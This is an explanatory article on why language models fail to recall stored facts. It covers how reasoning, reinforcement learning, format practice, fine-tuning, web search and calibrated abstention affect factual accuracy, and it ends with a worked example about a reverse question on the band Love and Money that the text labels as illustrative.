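A developer could still treat false facts in the model's reasoning as a sign that its answer may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only reasoning samples that mention at least one fact would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same filters would raise accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively.

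Much of the gain came from choosing reasoning that mentions any facts at all, which requires no search. Checking every fact with a search engine makes little sense for someone who could use it to find the answer directly. The researchers suggest that developers could also reward correct intermediate facts during training.

### When thinking is worth its cost

On WikiProfile, refusals are rare and don't affect the scores, but in ordinary use, thinking can also change how often a model attempts an answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured this on 800 questions from SimpleQA. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. Each cell in the table gives the figure without thinking, or with as little as the model allows, followed by the figure with thinking.

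| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1%, 41.4% | 24.5%, 14.9% | 45%, 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0%, 22.1% | 82.4%, 40.6% | 15%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6%, 22.4% | 29.1%, 48.1% | 30%, 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0%, 25.9% | 37.5%, 46.3% | 38%, 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8%, 3.3% | 77.1%, 30.0% | 5%, 10% |

GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers with thinking and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave many more right answers, but it attempted far more questions, and its answers were hardly more reliable. For a user who can't easily check an answer, that is a poor trade. (Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini only 256 tokens to think with here. A larger allowance improved its accuracy.)

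Qwen3-8B gained no right answers at all. Zhao and colleagues explain such cases with a result from information theory. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, and $\hat R$ the answer it finally gives. If the model can't look anything up, then

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do. Thinking can bring out what a model has stored, or combine it, but it can't supply a fact that the model has no information about.

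Once a model is thinking, making it think longer adds little. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found no consistent rise in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini had almost the same accuracy when it used more than eight times as many tokens. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Most of the new errors in models like this were on questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less.

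Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of something like confirmation bias in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. In one case, the model suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure". At the lowest reasoning setting, wrong answers first appeared, on average, 46% of the way through the reasoning. At the highest, they appeared 17% of the way through, and the model kept returning to them.

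Even brief thinking uses many more tokens than a direct answer. At its low setting, GPT-5 averaged 477 thinking tokens per SimpleQA question, whereas a name or a date takes only a few. Most of this thinking makes no difference on easier facts. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 needed thinking to recall about 22% of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro needed it for about 15%. The models either recalled the rest without thinking or failed to recall them even with it.

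Ideally, a model would think only when it needed to, but Calderon and colleagues write in their blog post that it remains unclear how to determine this. A model would have to recognise that its direct answer was unreliable. In the vocabulary test by Xia and colleagues, variation among answers was a better sign of unreliability than stated confidence, so a developer could sample a few short answers and turn thinking on only if they differ. This would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

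Thinking is most likely to change the result when a question is about an obscure subject or asks the model to name something from a description. It matters less for well-known facts, which strong models usually recall without it.

When a model has been trained to think, it makes sense to leave thinking on if accuracy matters more than speed or cost. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt as well helps only slightly. Ma and Hewitt found that it raised scores on their two recall tests by an average of 0.8 percentage points. For a model without this training, such as Gemma 3, the same kind of prompt may make a single answer less dependable.

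Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 can't recall 11–12% of the WikiProfile facts, and they would probably not recall many of these if they thought for longer than their default settings allow. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 think ten times longer on SimpleQA, a combined score for accuracy and reliability stayed at about 52%.

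## Choosing a repair: training, looking facts up, or declining to answer

When thinking doesn't help a model recall a fact, the next step depends on whether the model has stored it. If the model never stored the name of the bassist in the band Love and Money, it needs a search tool, more parameters or training text that contains the name. If it stored the name but can't recall it, further training may help, even if that training never mentions the band.

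### Rewarding a model's own right answers

In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model answers the same question several times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it widely for mathematics and programming. In a common version called GRPO, the score $r_i$ of answer $i$ becomes a weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

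where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question. A positive weight raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. If one answer in eight is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer gets a weight of 2.6 and each wrong one −0.4. If four are right, the weights are 1 and −1, so a rare right answer gets a stronger push. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

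In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. They told the models to answer without reasoning, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The table shows their accuracy figures, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
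|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 39.1% |
| PopQA (many rare subjects) | 20.5% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average across the first three tests but didn't rise on SimpleQA, probably because the models rarely produced a right answer to reward. Model size made little difference, and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Lowering the probability of wrong answers seems to matter too, because fine-tuning the smaller models only on their own right answers raised the Natural Questions average to just 29.7%.

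To show that the models had not simply learned new facts, Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. They also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among the Natural Questions items a model initially got wrong, training corrected only 6–13% of those where the right answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% where it had appeared 9–16 times, and about 84% where it had appeared at least 65 times. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones.

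This is good evidence that the model didn't memorize the answers, but it may still have become better at guessing. A model trained on thousands of questions can learn which answers are common and how specific they should be. The PopQA results give some reason to suspect this, since ordinary fine-tuning produced 5.3 of the 6.5 points gained there. However, Yang and colleagues found that such fine-tuning did little for recall elsewhere.

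The grading may also have inflated the gains. When the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found that their grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it did reject some that people accepted, about 11% of all answers from before training and 5% from after. If the sample is typical, about six points of the measured gain came from answers becoming easier to grade. The difference could be due to chance because the sample is small, and six points would not explain the whole gain on Natural Questions.

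The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Questions that a model never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training only on questions that it already got right more than half the time produced 31%. This is what one would expect from the GRPO formula, as long as the model occasionally produces a right answer during training.

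### Training a model to think about facts

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a similar method but left thinking on. An answer earned a full point if it matched the reference exactly and half a point if it only contained the reference. The exact-match score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A looser score rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%; for this one, another model first extracted the answer from the response. Most of the 27-point gain in exact matches therefore came from giving answers in the expected form.

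They base their argument that the model learned to use existing knowledge on other tests, which it had not trained for. The looser score rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. The paper's main text describes no check for facts that appear in both the training and test questions, so the paper's evidence is weaker than Yang and colleagues'.

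It is also unclear whether the model learned to think better. Its average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. In many cases where the trained model was right and the original was wrong, the trained model just stated the answer earlier.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write down useful facts before answering. They gave each model a question and up to ten short statements from related documents, leaving out any statement that contained the answer. In the first stage, the model added its own statements and earned a reward if an untrained copy answered correctly from the longer list. In the second stage, the model answered questions itself after thinking.

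After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B with thinking on improved from 51.2% to 59.5% on TriviaQA and from 17.8% to 21.2% on PopQA. Qwen3-8B hardly improved on PopQA, from 22.3% to 22.5%. Prompting a model to recite relevant knowledge first worked almost as well without any training. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.2% across four tests that the models had not trained for, compared with 38.9% for the full method. The models received the related statements in these tests, so the tests were not closed-book. In the one closed-book comparison, on multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.0% after the first stage.

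Ying and colleagues tried to show that the added statements came from the weights by having GPT-4o check whether each one followed from the supplied statements. GPT-4o judged that 80–96% did not, but invented statements wouldn't follow from them either. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had one of the highest shares, at 95%, and was the exception to the general improvement.

Ying and colleagues also took correct statements that the trained 7B model had written, hid the end of each, and asked models to fill it in. The trained model succeeded 35.2% of the time, while untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters stayed below 27%. They interpret this as better access to stored facts. However, the trained model had an advantage because it had written the statements, and the untrained models might have failed because they had never stored the facts.

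Unlike WikiProfile, none of these three projects first checked which facts a model had stored. Running WikiProfile on an open model before and after training would be a better test. If the training improves only recall, the share of facts stored should stay about the same while the share recalled directly rises.

### Practising different kinds of request

A model can also learn a fact thoroughly and still fail to produce it when the request is phrased in an unfamiliar way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with invented countries and capitals in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of a small, 410-million-parameter model in two stages.

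In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a short dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, both were trained on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Both could then complete more than 99% of the new statements they were tested on. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form that neither copy had been trained on, the first copy never gave the right capital, while the second gave it 97.7% of the time.

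The practice also worked when it used wrong capitals (63.9% accuracy on the list items) or currencies instead of capitals (90.0%). The first copy's accuracy stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the new statements.

The researchers then showed that the first copy had the facts all along. They gave it a list item and replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a statement about another country. The copy then named the capital of the country in the list item about 95% of the time. This is evidence that not every recall failure comes from a half-learned fact.

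A company teaching a small model facts from its own documents would do well to include some questions and answers. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms, accuracy on list items about the other facts rose from zero to 38%. It reached 74% when they wrote 20% of the facts that way. Rewording 5% of the facts as different statements had almost no effect.

The method is less promising for GPT-5. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60% of the list items without the practice, presumably because it had seen similar requests in pretraining, and leading models have seen far more. Tests with WikiProfile also showed no detectable effect of wording. The benefit was narrow too, since practice raised accuracy on requests of the form "X's capital is" only from 3.9% to 16.5%. Jang and colleagues did not test reverse questions.

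### How specialist training can harm recall

Further training can also make recall worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the medical questions rose from 58.1% to 59.4%, but its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Its score on general multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

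Their remedy, Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD), penalizes the model for drifting away from its original predictions on ordinary text. During the medical training, the model also reads passages from Wikipedia, and the method minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{medical}}+1.5\times\operatorname{mean}_t\,\min\!\big(D(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\,5\big).$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the new and original versions of the model assign to the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The cap of 5 keeps a few tokens from dominating. The method needs no questions or answers about the facts it is meant to protect.

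| Model | TriviaQA before | After medical training | After medical training with RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.03% | 43.95% | 51.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.96% | 23.27% | 23.68% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.57% | 1.04% | 9.04% |

RAD recovered about a third of what Llama had lost, but almost none of what the larger Qwen model had lost. Training on the same Wikipedia passages without comparing against the original model's predictions made Llama worse, at 32.87%, so the improvement came from that comparison.

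The fall from 65.03% to 43.95% overstates the damage to recall. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that Llama had answered correctly only before the medical training. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four worked examples added to the prompt, Llama answered 90% of the 300 correctly. If few questions changed from wrong to right after the training, failures to give the fact account for at most about 5 of the 21 points lost. Before retraining a model that seems to have forgotten facts, a developer should try adding worked examples to the prompt.

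### Looking facts up

A search tool can supply a fact whether the model failed to store it or failed to recall it. It also suits facts newer than the training data. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud company, tested six models with web search on questions from that day's BBC News, which covered events the models could not have stored. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that with five options to choose from, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7% and GPT-5 85%.

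The models' accuracy fell by 11–22 percentage points when they had to answer without multiple-choice options, so even the best model must have missed about 15% of the open questions. Of the errors on the multiple-choice questions, 38.8% occurred because the models didn't find a useful source. Another 32.7% occurred because they used a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC's, and some of those answers may have been defensible. The models were least accurate on Hindi questions, averaging 79.3%, and often consulted English sources for them.

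Models had more trouble with questions that contained false assumptions, so a search tool doesn't protect a user who misremembers a detail. When the researchers changed one detail in each question and added "insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option, GPT-5 got 19% right, barely better than chance, and the best model, Grok 4, got 70%.

Breaking news is probably harder to look up than a settled fact with its own Wikipedia page, so these error rates don't show how well search would repair the failures on WikiProfile. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its search test and 35% fewer on its closed-book test. The two tests use different questions, so comparing their results doesn't measure the gain from search either. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the WikiProfile questions with Google Search while they were building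 the benchmark, so they could measure the gain just by grading those answers.

Search takes time and costs money, and it can't easily supply every fact a model uses in passing while writing a long answer. Calderon and colleagues argue for improving recall, because stored knowledge makes a model faster and more fluent and lets it combine facts from different areas.

### Declining to answer, or admitting doubt

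A model that can't recall a fact or look it up could decline to answer, but it's hard to know when it should. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model's confidence must be calibrated and must also *discriminate*, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline.

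The standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In Xia and colleagues' vocabulary test, the figure for variation among answers was 73–81%, which is in the same range.

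This isn't good enough to remove most errors without also withholding many right answers. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. At 0.85 it had to withhold about 28%, and the share withheld fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, since that fits the other figures. Out of 100 questions, the model would then go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. About 12% of its remaining answers would be wrong, and it would decline 39 questions it had previously answered correctly.

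Yona and colleagues recommend that a model give its answer but say how sure it is. For example, it should say "I'm not certain, but it may be Love and Money" when it might well give a different answer if asked again. They call the ability to recognize and act on one's own uncertainty *metacognition*, and acknowledge that current models are poor at expressing uncertainty. Even a model that expressed it well would give no warning of a mistake it makes every time. Yona and colleagues say that only expanding the model's knowledge can fix such errors, but if the fact is already stored, better recall could fix them too.

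The paper also attributes most progress on factual questions to models storing more facts. That doesn't fit the WikiProfile results for Gemini 3 Pro, whose improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro came almost entirely from recall. (Yona is an author of both papers.)

A model's uncertainty may be more useful for deciding when to search than when to stay silent. Suppose the model in the simulation looked up the 59 questions instead of declining them, and that search gave the right answer 90% of the time. It would get about 89 of the 100 questions right. Searching for all 100 would get 90 right, so searching only when unsure would save 41 searches and add about one error. An imperfect signal does much less harm here, because when the model doubts an answer it had right, it spends a little time on a needless search instead of withholding the answer.

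### One rare fact, asked in reverse

The reverse question about the little-known band Love and Money is "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?" Calderon and colleagues don't publish results for single facts, so the following results are invented. With thinking off, a model answers "Deacon Blue" six times out of eight and "Love and Money" twice.

The developer first gives the model the Wikipedia passage, cut off before Paterson's name, and the model supplies the name seven times out of eight. The developer then asks directly who the bassist was, without the passage, and the model again answers correctly seven times. It has evidently stored the fact and can recall it in the direction Wikipedia states it. A larger model isn't necessary, and more text in the same order would probably do little for the reverse question.

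Search is the best choice for someone who just wants the answer. A search engine can match "Bobby Paterson" and "Friends Again" to the band's page whichever name comes first in the text. If search isn't available, thinking is the next best choice. It helps with both rare facts and reverse questions, though nobody seems to have published a figure for rare facts asked in reverse. If the answers still vary after thinking, the model should name the most likely band and say it is unsure.

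Retraining a model to fix a question about one band makes no sense, but it might be worthwhile if hundreds of similar questions fail. When two answers in eight are right, reinforcement learning can reward those two. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training corrected at least half of the errors on questions where the right answer came up about this often, though those models were much smaller than GPT-5 and the questions were not specifically reversed. If the right answer almost never came up, training on added text that names the bassist before the band would be a better option. Golovneva and colleagues proposed this kind of training for the reversal curse. After either repair, the developer should retest the direct questions and some unrelated facts, in case the training has made the model worse at answering them.

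If the model had failed both context tasks and the direct question, the fact would probably be missing from the model, and a right answer to the reverse question would most likely be a guess. Rewarding lucky guesses is a poor way to teach a fact, so the developer would instead need to add text about the band or give the model a search tool.
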